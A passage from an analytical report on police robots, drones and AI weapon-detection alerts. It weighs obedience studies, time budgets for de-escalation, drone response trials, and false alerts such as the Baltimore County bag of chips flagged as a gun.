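A security machine may also have to enforce an order. In *What Happens When Robots Punish?* (Jois and Wagner, 2021), 40 people sorted colored chips against the clock while wearing a plywood exoskeleton. After a mistake, a recorded voice told them to stop work for ten seconds. Each person did two rounds, and in one of them the exoskeleton also locked their arms. For half the participants, the machine imposed these punishments by itself. For the rest, an experimenter triggered them with a button, and the recorded voice was the experimenter's.

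People complied fully in 30 of 40 rounds when the human was in charge and in 21 of 40 when the robot was. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their test treated each person's two rounds as independent. People probably behaved similarly in both rounds, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.036 suggests.

The same exoskeleton locked people's arms in both groups, so the difference, if it is real, came from who was in charge or whose voice people heard. This suggests that the operator of a remote-controlled robot keeps some authority if the person knows the operator is there. But Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared robots that seemed autonomous with a remote-controlled one and found no difference in obedience. About half of their participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop.

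It is also unclear whether a robot should act like an authority. Jois and Wagner describe an experiment by Mizumaru and colleagues in which a robot asked people to stop using their phones while walking. More people complied when it approached them the way a security guard approaches someone breaking a rule. But the humanoid robot Pepper was less persuasive as an authority figure than as a helpful peer, according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*. A stern manner may work for a small public request but fail when the robot is giving advice.

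These experiments were low-stakes, so their exact percentages will not carry over to an armed standoff. But people disobeyed robots more often than humans, and that matters for any machine that uses more force when someone ignores its order. If the Manitoba rates applied, 14 percent of people would disobey a human and 54 percent a robot, so nearly four times as many would face the next level of force. Drones like Deltona's could therefore pepper-spray people who would have obeyed an officer.

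### People in crisis and people who fear the machine

The volunteers in these laboratory experiments were mostly students, working in a quiet room on a task they understood. Someone who is psychotic, suicidal or drunk may react very differently. A man who already believes someone is watching him could take a drone outside his window as confirmation. Another person might find a machine less threatening than a uniformed officer, particularly after a bad experience with the police. The obedience experiments do not show which reaction is more common.

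In the police cases, drones have mostly helped people in crisis by finding them or showing what they were doing. Yucaipa's drones located a young person in a mental health crisis, and Fairfax County's showed that a person thought to be an archer was holding a stick. We don't know from either case how the person felt about the drone, and a department that reports only the result won't find out.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of how a well-meant design can frighten someone. A robot quietly follows a person walking home alone at night, keeping what its designers consider a safe distance. The person hears something matching their pace, and then the robot speeds up to overtake them. An officer who keeps back is usually giving a person room, but a robot that keeps its distance while following someone may seem to be stalking them.

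A frightened person who attacks a robot may be able to claim self-defense. The defense requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent, even if that belief is wrong. Because a robot is only property, a person may be justified in destroying it even when the threat is fairly minor. Zhu and colleagues were writing about ground robots in public places, and the defense could be narrower during a lawful arrest. They also think the defense is weaker against drones, which usually stay farther away, though the drone in Sacramento came within inches of a man's hand.

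This creates a new risk that a person will hit a patrol robot out of fear, the robot will report an attack, and officers will arrive expecting someone violent. Damage to the robot is acceptable, but its report still has to make clear that nobody was hurt and that the person may have been frightened.

Some groups are also likely to be more afraid than others. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which women were less receptive than men to patrolling police robots, and note that police have often deployed robots in low-income Black neighborhoods. A campus trial with young male volunteers could miss the people most likely to be afraid.

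### Judgment and supervision from a screen

Chicago's course was designed for officers under stress and time pressure, and a remote operator should have less of both. The operator can also replay a recording and hear what colleagues see in it.

Sacramento shows that this isn't enough. Deputies had a clear view of the man, plenty of time and nobody in the room with him, but they still explained his behavior as faking or preparing an ambush. Chicago's course encouraged the habit of asking whether someone behaving strangely might need help, which seems just as useful to someone flying a drone. The course should carry over to human operators, though its effect may be smaller if they are calmer to begin with.

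The Chicago result provides almost no evidence about software. Stress does not cause a program to label a phone as a gun, so calming techniques such as breathing exercises would not correct the error. Designers could make the program display a second possible explanation beside the first, but they would have to test whether operators pay attention to it.

Robots could make supervision easier, because a supervisor can watch the video live, stop an operator who is moving too fast, and later review every encounter, including the peaceful ones that force reports leave out. But a supervisor with a live feed can also order force, and in Dallas it was commanders who decided to use the bomb. If the machine chooses its own actions, someone also has to review the software's settings and be able to change them.

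### Blocking a school shooter

The most dramatic result for a robot in a violent confrontation comes from a virtual reality experiment. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), 150 men from a university played a gunman in a replica of Columbine High School. They had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as they could. In most versions, two wheeled robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way.

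The "aggressive" robots predicted where the gunman would be five seconds later and raced there. The "passive" ones followed five meters behind him. Some robots added flashing lights and a siren, and some also released puffs of smoke. Each version had about 30 participants.

| Version | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
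| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The aggressive robot with all its features on cut the number of victims by 46.6 percent compared with no robot. Most of the reduction came from the smoke, which kept participants from seeing people to shoot. Adding lights and a siren made no significant difference to the number of victims, and neither did approaching aggressively once there was smoke.

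The robots obstructed the gunman rather than de-escalating the encounter. They could not talk, and the participants had instructions to kill as many people as possible, so nobody could calm down, surrender or change his mind. The experiment measured the number of victims, not whether the gunman became less agitated or whether police could have captured him alive. A machine that rushes at someone with a siren would probably raise the tension in almost any other encounter.

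Obstruction may still be the right aim when someone is shooting children, and halving the number of victims would be an enormous benefit. But the size of the effect in a real school is uncertain, because the simulated robots had perfect information about the gunman's location and real smoke could slow both escaping students and the officers trying to find them. The paper also describes the group with no robot inconsistently, first as coming from an earlier study and elsewhere as part of this one. If it came from an earlier study, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot or no robot, which weakens the 46.6 percent figure but not the comparison between robots with and without smoke.

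A vendor could fairly cite this experiment as evidence that a machine can delay an active shooter, but not that it would de-escalate a fight, a mental health crisis or a standoff.

### What carries over

The table applies to machines that confront people. "Remote" means that a human operator makes every consequential choice and speaks through the machine.

| Component | Human evidence | Machine evidence | Verdict on transfer |
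|---|---|---|---|
| Considering other explanations | Less force in Chicago, with better judgment in tests | Video corrected a mistake in Fairfax County, but Sacramento deputies still assumed hostility | Likely for trained remote operators; unknown for software |
| Time, distance and cover | Longer encounters and fewer injuries in Tempe, with no less force overall | Sacramento deputies disarmed a man from a distance; Dallas police used the same advantage to kill | Likely, if officers also stay back and the rules require waiting |
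| Supervision | Self-reports from Indianapolis | Live video and full recordings make it easier, but commanders can also order force remotely | Plausible for remote machines; autonomous ones need a different kind of review |
| Better talk | Better communication in Virginia Beach and Tempe, with no less force overall | A human voice through a drone preceded a surrender in Tulsa; people obey robots less than humans | Plausible with a human speaker; doubtful with a synthetic voice |
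| Withdrawing from the encounter | None | None, and a drone that stays overhead may undo it | Unknown |

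## Working out whether machine speed leaves time to de-escalate

Keeping a machine at a distance helps only if the person has time to respond before someone acts. A fast drone may spot a knife and release pepper gel sooner than an officer could, but it can't make a frightened man understand an order faster. A buyer can judge whether the machine's speed will help the man by breaking the encounter into steps and adding up how many seconds each takes.

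### A time budget for someone running with a knife

A machine that gives someone a chance to obey before it uses force must detect the threat, give a warning, allow time to comply, and intervene only if the person doesn't. To comply, the person has to hear the warning, understand it, decide to obey and move. Better sensors and motors shorten only detection and intervention. The warning still takes as long as the words take to say, and the time needed to comply depends on the person.

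In the worst case, a man with a knife starts running at someone just as he comes into the machine's view. The time to spare is:

spare time = distance ÷ closing speed − (detect + warn + comply + intervene)

The distance is the gap between the man and the nearest person he could hurt, who may be much closer to him than the machine is. The closing speed is how fast that gap shrinks.

To illustrate, suppose a man 40 meters away runs at 5 meters a second, so he arrives in 8 seconds. If the machine takes 0.5 seconds to detect him, 2 to warn him and 1 to intervene, and he needs 3 to comply, the steps take 6.5 seconds, leaving 1.5 to spare. If he starts 15 meters away, he arrives in 3 seconds, which is 3.5 seconds too soon.

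A faster machine would not leave enough time to de-escalate at 15 meters. Even if it detected and intervened instantly, the warning and the man's response would still take 5 seconds, in which he could run 25 meters. Instant detection and intervention would save only 1.5 seconds, less than the 2 seconds gained by moving bystanders back 10 meters.

The formula suits knives and other weapons that work at arm's length. A pistol bullet crosses 40 meters in roughly a tenth of a second, so against a gun people need cover more than distance. A negative result doesn't mean police must immediately stop a man standing 15 meters away with a knife. He may never run, and while he stands still they have time to talk to him.

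### Replacing the assumed times with measured ones

The assumed running speed is realistic. In the 1980s Dennis Tueller, a police lieutenant in Salt Lake City, had officers play attackers with knives and found that an average person covered 21 feet in about 1.5 seconds, according to Police1's *Research*. That averages 4.3 meters a second from a standing start, and most people would go faster over a longer distance. Trainers turned the drill into a "21-foot rule" for how close a person with a knife could safely be. In controlled tests, the criminologist William Sandel found that 21 feet was too short for officers to draw and fire safely, although they had a better chance if they moved.

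Officers can detect a threat in about the time assumed for the machine, but take longer to intervene. Lexipol, a company that writes police policies and training, describes traffic-stop experiments in which officers reacted to an armed threat in less than half a second, then needed almost two more seconds to move, draw and fire an aimed shot. A machine that intervened in 1 second would save about a second.

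At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, "Police, drop the knife" takes about 1.6 seconds to say. "This is a police drone. An officer is speaking to you. Please put the knife down" takes more than 6 seconds, and a running man could cover 32 meters in that time. The longer warning makes clear that a human is in charge, which may make him more likely to obey, so an operator should give it before anyone starts running.

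How long people take to comply is the least certain number in the time budget. In *Law and orders*, a law review article, Harmon (2023) observes that scholars rarely study police commands and that departments give officers almost no guidance on how or when to issue them. Designers therefore have no established waiting time to copy into software.

An informal test published by Police1 gives a rough lower limit on how long people take to respond to a command. Seated volunteers launched a mock attack when they heard a beep, which took them about 1.2 seconds on average and 2 seconds at the slowest. Hearing and reacting to a sound accounts for only about 0.15 seconds of that, so they spent most of the time moving. Getting up is a bigger movement than dropping a knife, but the volunteers were waiting for the signal and already knew what to do. Someone who has to make sense of an unexpected voice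 from a drone could easily need the 3 seconds assumed above.

### People who need longer to obey

No one appears to have measured how long people who are deaf, drunk or in a mental health crisis take to comply. The table shows how much that time affects the distance needed at 5 meters a second with a 2-second warning. The 10- and 30-second rows are illustrative times for a confused or frightened person, not measurements.

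| Time to comply | Distance needed with the assumed machine | Distance needed with an instant machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, as in the beep test | 23.5 m | 16 m |
| 3 seconds | 32.5 m | 25 m |
| 10 seconds | 67.5 m | 60 m |
| 30 seconds | 167.5 m | 160 m |
| Cannot hear the warning | No distance is enough | No distance is enough |

A machine that reacts instantly saves 7.5 meters in each of the first four rows. That is almost a third of the distance for an alert volunteer, but less than 5 percent for someone who needs half a minute.

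A longer wait doesn't help a deaf man if the machine only speaks. He needs a light, a written message or a gesture, and he has to be looking toward it. To an operator watching on a screen, his failure to respond may look like defiance. A hearing person could have the same problem if a siren or the drone's rotors drown out the words.

Repeating an order faster may make things worse for someone who is drunk, psychotic or terrified. Law Officer, a police trade publication, argues that countdown ultimatums give a person less time just when they are least able to understand and to control their movements. It also says that adults comply more reliably when officers treat them fairly than when officers rush them, and that the ICAT training guide tells officers to avoid ultimatums. An automated system that issues an order, waits a fixed few seconds and then sprays is giving an ultimatum, even if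 its recorded voice is polite.

Obeying an order can also look like an attack. In 2016 an officer in El Cajon, California, pointed a gun at Alfred Olango and repeatedly ordered him to take his hand out of his pocket. Olango then quickly pulled out an object and held it toward the officer in what looked like a shooting stance. An officer killed him, and the object turned out to be a vaping device. Nobody can know whether Olango was trying to obey, but the officer had ordered him to take out his hand. A machine that treats the first sudden movement as an attack could use force against someone who is complying.

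### Reacting to a person who already has a gun

When someone is holding a gun, there is only a fraction of a second to react. Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, tested 24 men with policing experience, most of them from tactical teams, against 30 students playing suspects. Each officer stood 10 feet from a suspect who held a gun either at their side or to their own head. With his own gun already aimed, the officer ordered the suspect to put the weapon down. Most suspects had instructions to try to shoot the officer, and the rest surrendered.

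In an experiment with wax bullets, suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after their gun hand first moved, and officers fired an average of 0.39 seconds after the same movement. The suspect fired first in 49 percent of the 159 timed exchanges, the officer fired first in 39 percent, and they fired together in the rest. Officers in real encounters would probably be slower, because those in the experiment knew that a gun was present and faced a single stationary suspect in a well-lit room.

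Blair and colleagues use this result to argue that it may be unreasonable to expect an officer to wait until the gun moves. Waiting does put officers at risk. They describe a sergeant in Conroe, Texas, who took cover behind a car door and repeatedly ordered a man to put down a shotgun. The man shot the sergeant, who lost an eye.

But the argument applies only when a person is in the line of fire. If the man can hit only a robot, its operator can wait to see whether he is raising his gun to shoot or to hand it over. Faster reactions would matter more if the robot were protecting a hostage, but even then, faster decisions are less accurate. Blair and colleagues cite an earlier test in which officers took an average of 0.31 seconds to react to a single light. When they had to read a pattern of lights before deciding whether to shoot, they took 0.56 seconds, and 9 percent of them still fired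 when they shouldn't have.

### Lowering the gun to avoid mistaken shots

Mistaken shootings like Olango's are a substantial minority of police shootings. Los Angeles officers wrongly perceived a deadly threat in 30 of 211 shootings between 2013 and 2017, according to police figures cited in *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021). A study in Philadelphia found the same error in about one in ten shootings.

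Taylor, a former officer, tested whether where officers point or hold their guns affects such mistakes. He randomly assigned 313 officers to start a simulator scene with the gun aimed at the person, held at chest height ("high-ready") or held at navel height ("low-ready"). Remsberg describes the scene in *Study*, an article for police officers. A dispatcher said a possible trespasser appeared to be holding a gun. The officer then faced a man with his hands in his jacket pockets. After six seconds, the man quickly pulled out either a gun or a phone and pointed it at the officer.

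| Starting position | Average time to fire at a gun | Officers who shot the man with a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed | 0.51 seconds | 64% |
| High-ready | Not significantly different | Over 50% |
| Low-ready | 0.62 seconds | 30% |

Every officer who faced the gun fired at it, so the lower position did not stop anyone from responding to a real threat. It delayed the shot by 0.11 seconds and cut the rate of mistaken shots by more than half. The randomized experiment provides good evidence, though it used a simulator without the distractions of a real call, as Taylor told Wyoming Public Media (2020). The dispatcher's warning also made a mistaken shot more likely from any position.

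The delay, which Taylor calls almost insignificant, may matter in exchanges as close as those Blair and colleagues staged. By a rough calculation from the spread of their results, adding 0.11 seconds would cut the share of exchanges in which the officer fired first from about four in ten to about one in ten. But even the officers who fired first did so by less than 0.2 seconds, so most suspects would still have got a shot off. Cover would protect an officer better than an aimed gun would. Taylor wants more research before departments write rules about gun position.

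A designer would also need to know why the low position works, and Taylor's experiment can't separate two possible explanations. The extra tenth of a second may let officers see what the object is, or officers may see more of the man when their own arms and gun are not in the way. If the benefit comes from the delay, a short pause before a drone's operator can fire might prevent mistakes too. The pause might add little if the benefit comes from the clearer view, because nothing blocks the drone's camera.

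### Minutes gained by a drone that arrives first

Machine speed can save minutes before a confrontation begins. In Chula Vista, California, which started the country's first drone-as-first-responder program in 2018, someone called 911 about a man waving a small gun outside a taco shop. Governing's *First Responder Drones Improve Police Response and Efficiency* reports that a drone arrived in under a minute, before any patrol car. The man then lit a cigarette with the "gun," which was a novelty lighter, and the drone operator told officers this before they approached him, according to Government Technology.

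Like the man with the stick in Fairfax County, he never had to comply with anything. The police had time to correct the caller's mistake because the drone arrived early, before officers had come close. An officer already standing in front of him with a gun drawn would have had half a second to correct it.

The best response-time figures come from a trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, run by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls it the first randomized trial of a program that uses drones as first responders. It covered 652 drone deployments between December 2025 and April 2026. The median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call for drones and 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. Pilots listened to 911 calls live and could launch before a dispatcher had processed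 them, so almost half the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer.

The gap of nearly eight minutes may partly reflect officers taking their time once a pilot reports that nobody is in danger, as well as the drone's speed. Still, response times also improved on calls without a drone, which suggests that the program freed officers for other work.

Other departments report similar results, but not from randomized trials. The table uses figures from ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD chief describes how police have been using drones as first responders* (2026), a presentation by the Las Vegas police (LVMPD), the City of Bloomington's *Police drones offer a new view for public safety*, and a marketing guide from Skydio.

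| Place | Drone arrived first | Calls cleared without officers |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 74%, when both went | 19.5% |
| Los Angeles | 73% | Not given |
| Las Vegas | Nearly 70% | Not given |
| Bloomington, Minnesota | 47% | Not given |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 80% | 41% |

Lakewood's figures come from the company that sells the drones, and its 41 percent is about twice the rate in the Maryland trial. The two departments may send drones to different kinds of calls. The Maryland figure is the better starting point for a buyer estimating the results of a new program. Bloomington's pilot lasted only two weeks, but its result suggests that officers may arrive before the drone about half the time.

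Arrival times are hard to compare because agencies start counting at different moments. WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) gives an average of just over one minute from Montgomery County's dashboard, which probably counted from takeoff and not from the call. Chula Vista's reported average was 148 seconds in its police department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020), but four to five minutes in Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025), compared with six to nine minutes for officers. Tucson expects its drones to arrive within two to three minutes in a one-year pilot, according to Cree's *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* (2026). Tucson should say whether it counts from the 911 call.

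### Whether an early drone leads to less force

No study has yet shown that sending a drone first reduces police use of force. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* offers the reasonable theory that an early view gives officers more time to choose what to do. According to Police Magazine, a Montgomery County commander told state lawmakers that one drone feed had helped avoid what could well have become a police shooting. But in February 2026, CLJC, a criminal justice center at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the claims made for police drones and rated the evidence on de-escalation and force as only anecdotal.

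Calls cleared without officers are a poor substitute for that evidence. Pilots cleared the 19.5 percent in Maryland because they saw nothing on the screen that required an officer, and most of those calls would probably have ended peacefully anyway. Officers still attend the calls most likely to end in force, so the 19.5 percent is weak evidence of a fall in risk.

The Maryland trial was also far too small to measure a change in force. Blair and colleagues cite a national estimate that police use force in 1.6 percent of their contacts with the public. At that rate, 652 calls would include about 10 uses of force. Detecting a 20 percent reduction would require about 350 uses of force in the comparison group alone, or roughly 22,000 calls. Mourtgos has since studied a large urban department, partly to find out whether drones affect police use of force.

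San Francisco's police designed a larger experiment in which pilots flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone to an eligible call. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), the trial's registration, describes a plan to assign about 7,500 calls to drones over three months. These are lower-priority calls, and the planned outcomes are call times, how calls end and officer safety. The trial could show that drones save work, but it isn't set up to show that they reduce the use of force.

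### When faster action uses up the time

A machine can also arrive, threaten and act before the person has a chance to obey. The drones at Deltona High School can fly at about 60 miles an hour, or 27 meters a second. At that speed, a drone crosses 40 meters in 1.5 seconds, while the warning and response in the example take 5 seconds. Unless the pilot holds it back, the drone will hit someone who is still trying to understand the warning.

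A fast response may also be hard to stop. Officers who are firing rapidly don't stop the instant a threat ends, and researchers quoted by Police1 use 0.56 seconds as an example of the time needed to react. If a pilot took that long to react after seeing a student drop a knife, a drone at full speed would travel another 15 meters, and any pepper gel it had already fired couldn't be called back.

Human approval also takes time. If an officer needs 2 seconds to authorize force, the 1.5 seconds to spare at 40 meters become a shortfall of half a second. Designers could gain the same 2 seconds by having the system start farther away, putting a door between people, or having the officer watch from the beginning so that they already know the situation when asked to decide. The shortfall alone therefore wouldn't justify a vendor's proposal to let the software decide.

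Information can speed people up too. A drone that finds a suspect quickly lets officers surround him and wait, but it also lets them rush at him. If the operator has reported a gun, the officers arrive in the same state of mind as those in Taylor's simulator, and a false alarm could lead them to shoot. The conference paper *Assessment of Compliance Commands on Suspect Reactivity and Officer Response* cites the case of a man with a BB gun in a Walmart, whom police shot after startling him. Getting officers to him faster would not have given him more time to respond.

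### When to spend speed on waiting

A fast machine can wait longer than a slow one before it has to act. In the 40-meter example, waiting the spare 1.5 seconds would give the man with the knife 4.5 seconds to comply instead of 3. If the machine detected and intervened instantly, he could have 6. A designer who uses the faster hardware to intervene sooner gives him none of that extra time.

The latest safe moment to intervene depends on how far the man can run while the machine reacts. If he runs at 5 meters per second, a machine that takes 0.5 seconds to recognize a charge and 1 second to stop it must begin when he is 7.5 meters from the nearest person. An officer who takes about 2.5 seconds must begin at 12.5 meters. In practice the machine needs a larger margin, because a Taser can miss, pepper gel may not stop someone at once, and waiting until the last moment leaves no time for a second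 try. A buyer should ask for measured stopping times, including failures, before using this distance to set a minimum wait.

If he is standing still and nobody is within reach, there is no deadline. The operator can keep the drone back, ask the caller what they saw, and try another way of communicating with him if he doesn't respond. Officers can stay behind cover while a negotiator travels to the scene. An agency that gains eight minutes by sending a drone first should use them this way, unless someone is already being hurt or he moves toward a person he could reach before anyone could stop him.

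## Deciding when an AI alert may send officers

An early alert that falsely reports a gun can make an encounter more dangerous. A school or police department that buys alert software has to decide who checks an alert before officers leave and what those officers hear on the way.

### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. One had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches video from more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools for guns, flagged the bag as a gun. Police arrived 19 minutes later. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) reported that officers handcuffed one student, but the students say in a lawsuit that officers drew guns and handcuffed all four.

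The table combines the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) with details from the lawsuit, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). The students filed the suit on November 17, 2026, and no court has tested its claims.

| Time | What happened | Pause that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issued an alert. The lawsuit says Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image and passed it on. | Reviewers watch the video from before and after the flagged image |
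| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police official reviewed the alert and canceled it. | The cancellation withdraws the alert from every phone that received it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. The lawsuit says she sent a screenshot. | The principal first asks the safety office whether the alert is still active |
| After 7:17 | The school's officer called the local precinct, because school hours were over. | The officer or the precinct asks the same question |
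| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". | Officers watch from behind cover before they confront anyone |

The district had a review that caught the mistake within two minutes, although the students argue that it had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*. The district lacked a reliable way to stop people from acting on an alert that its reviewers had canceled.

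Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that a district spokesperson acknowledged the principal did not at first know about the cancellation. The students say the system sent a second text announcing the cancellation. Both accounts can be true if the principal missed that text.

Principals had no part in checking alerts. They received them only "for awareness purposes", according to the district's statement, reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. This was a poor arrangement because a principal who sees a picture of a student apparently holding a gun is likely to call the police, whatever the procedure is.

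The Baltimore Banner reported that one student had finished his chips and put the bag in his pocket by the time officers arrived. He raised his hands, but if he had reached for the bag to show them, officers expecting a gun would have seen him pull something out of his pocket.

### Officers who expect a gun

Paul Taylor, who ran the experiment on gun positions, had already tested almost exactly that situation in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), which put 306 working officers through a firearms simulator. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. Every officer heard a call about a possible trespasser. About a third heard nothing more, and the rest were randomly assigned to hear either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

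They then faced a scene much like the one in the gun-position experiment. About half saw the man pull out a phone, and the rest saw him pull out a gun.

| What officers heard about the man | Officers who shot him when he had a phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an object | 28% |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appeared to be talking on a cell phone | 6% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are much too large to be due to chance. The false report of a gun more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, while the accurate report cut it by more than three-quarters. There is therefore as much reason to tell officers when an object is harmless as to avoid falsely reporting a gun.

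Every officer who faced the real gun fired, whatever they had heard. Taylor informally observed that those who expected a phone fired much later. Wrongly telling officers that there is no gun could therefore get one of them killed.

The simulator exaggerates the danger in one respect, because few people quickly pull an object from a pocket and point it at the police. Officers in the experiment also couldn't step back, take cover or ask the man anything. Taylor's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) recommends tactics that give officers more time, since they will inevitably rely on what dispatchers tell them.

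In another simulator study, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020) found that the threat described by the dispatcher mattered more to officers' decisions than the suspect's race. Research by Gillooly, quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), found that on real calls about mental health or public assaults, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate the call high priority if the dispatch center had done so. That figure alone doesn't separate the dispatchers' influence from the seriousness of the calls. Police1 also describes a call about an elderly man "brandishing a revolver", whom police killed when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket.

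### Why most gun alerts are false

A gun detector can be extremely accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because cameras see so many harmless objects and so few guns. Suppose the software scans a million objects, of which ten are guns. It detects 95 percent of the guns and raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 harmless objects. The expected numbers are:

real guns flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

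false alarms = 999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

The software correctly classifies 99.99 percent of harmless objects, but about 91 percent of its alerts are false. If a human reviewer removes 90 percent of the false alarms and never dismisses a real gun, 10 false alarms remain for every 9.5 real guns. Just over half of the alerts that reach the police are still false.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

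| Arrangement | False alerts reaching police | Real guns reported | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 9.5 | 91% |
| Reviewer removes 90% of false alerts | 10 | 9.5 | 51% |
| Same reviewer, and the software detects every gun | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Same reviewer, but only one real gun in a million objects | 10 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Reviewer removes 99% of false alerts | 1 | 9.5 | 10% |

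Detecting every gun would hardly change the share of alerts that are false, although vendors often advertise detection rates. Raising fewer false alarms or having a better reviewer would help far more. The share also depends heavily on how common guns are, so a system that works acceptably at a border crossing could produce nearly all false alerts in a school.

The inputs in this example are invented, but Baltimore County's record seems to be worse. The students' lawsuit cites a finding by Maryland's inspector general for education that more than 99 percent of the district's Omnilert alerts were false positives that required no police response. With 99 false alerts for each real one, a reviewer would have to remove 99 percent of the false ones for half of the remaining alerts to be real.

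Such a record also makes the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer who canceled every alert without looking would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but might not notice a real threat. Buyers should therefore ask how many false alerts each camera produces, as well as how accurate the software is. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one false alert a year, reviewers would get about 19 a day.

### A misread license plate in San Francisco

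License-plate readers, which check passing cars against a list of wanted plates, cause a similar problem. A federal appeals court described one case in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014). On the night of March 30, 2009, a reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus. The resulting number was on the wanted list, but it belonged to a gray GMC truck.

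San Francisco trained its officers to check that a car's plate matches the number the camera read, and then to confirm that the plate is still listed as wanted. The officers in the camera car couldn't do the first check because the photograph was too blurry and they couldn't see the plate itself. They had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to other officers, without mentioning that nobody had read the plate, and asked the dispatcher to do the second check.

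Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus and recognized the first three characters of its plate. He knew the wanted plate belonged to a truck. He followed Green while he waited for backup and stopped behind her at a red light, but he didn't read the other four characters. At least four officers then pointed guns at Green, who did everything they asked. Kim handcuffed her while she knelt and ran her full plate number only after officers had searched her and the car.

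Kim had the time that de-escalation training teaches officers to create, and he used it to gather backup. The mismatch between a truck and a Lexus should have raised doubts, but the city's lawyers argued that it suggested a second crime, since thieves put stolen plates on other cars. Chicago's Sit-D course warns officers against fitting new facts to a first impression in this way.

The trial judge thought Kim could reasonably assume that the other officers had checked the plate, because they hadn't said otherwise. The appeals court ruled that this was not the only reasonable view and that a jury should decide. No city policy specified which officer had to read the plate. Nobody in the case disputed that an unconfirmed alert alone does not justify a stop.

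A check can also come too late. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, officers handcuffed a couple before a dispatcher reported that their plate was clear, according to Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate*. The camera had misread the plate's last character.

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) counted at least 27 mistakes involving fixed plate readers since 2018. Officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of these cases. The true share is probably lower, because the institute drew on news reports and court records, where gunpoint stops are more likely to appear. The institute is also suing two cities over these cameras. The cameras misread the plate in only about a third of the cases. In the rest, people had entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed them.

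The Roseville Police Department in California found that 1,011 of its 1,427 plate reader alerts about stolen or felony vehicles (71 percent) were misreads, but reports that none of these led to a stop. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the wanted plate number and calls the agency that listed it. An officer must then read the physical plate and repeat it to the dispatcher. These are the department's own figures, but they suggest that a department with time to check alerts carefully can use even a very inaccurate reader without stopping the wrong people.

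### What better image recognition can fix

Omnilert blamed its mistake on the lighting, the color of the bag and the way the student was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration. Better software should make fewer such errors, but recent tests of general-purpose AI models give some reason to doubt that AI perception will soon be reliable enough to use without a human check.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers wrote the questions in sets of four close variants and also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure.

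About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Roughly one failure in six involved an object that was overlapping or partly hidden, as objects in a person's hand usually are. Raising one Google model from low to high reasoning effort increased its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily.

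Kelly and colleagues did not test gun detectors, and they kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so their results can't be used to estimate Omnilert's error rate. They are more useful as a guide to testing. A vendor's demonstration with one gun and one phone resembles the single try. A buyer should repeat it with the same objects in different hands, at dusk and half hidden by a sleeve.

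They also show why software is a weak check on other software. When the five best models got four tries at each question and any correct answer counted, their success rate rose by only about one percentage point. A model that failed on a picture usually failed on it again. Different models also shared mistakes. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A second AI reviewing the first one's alert could easily mistake the same bag of chips for a gun.

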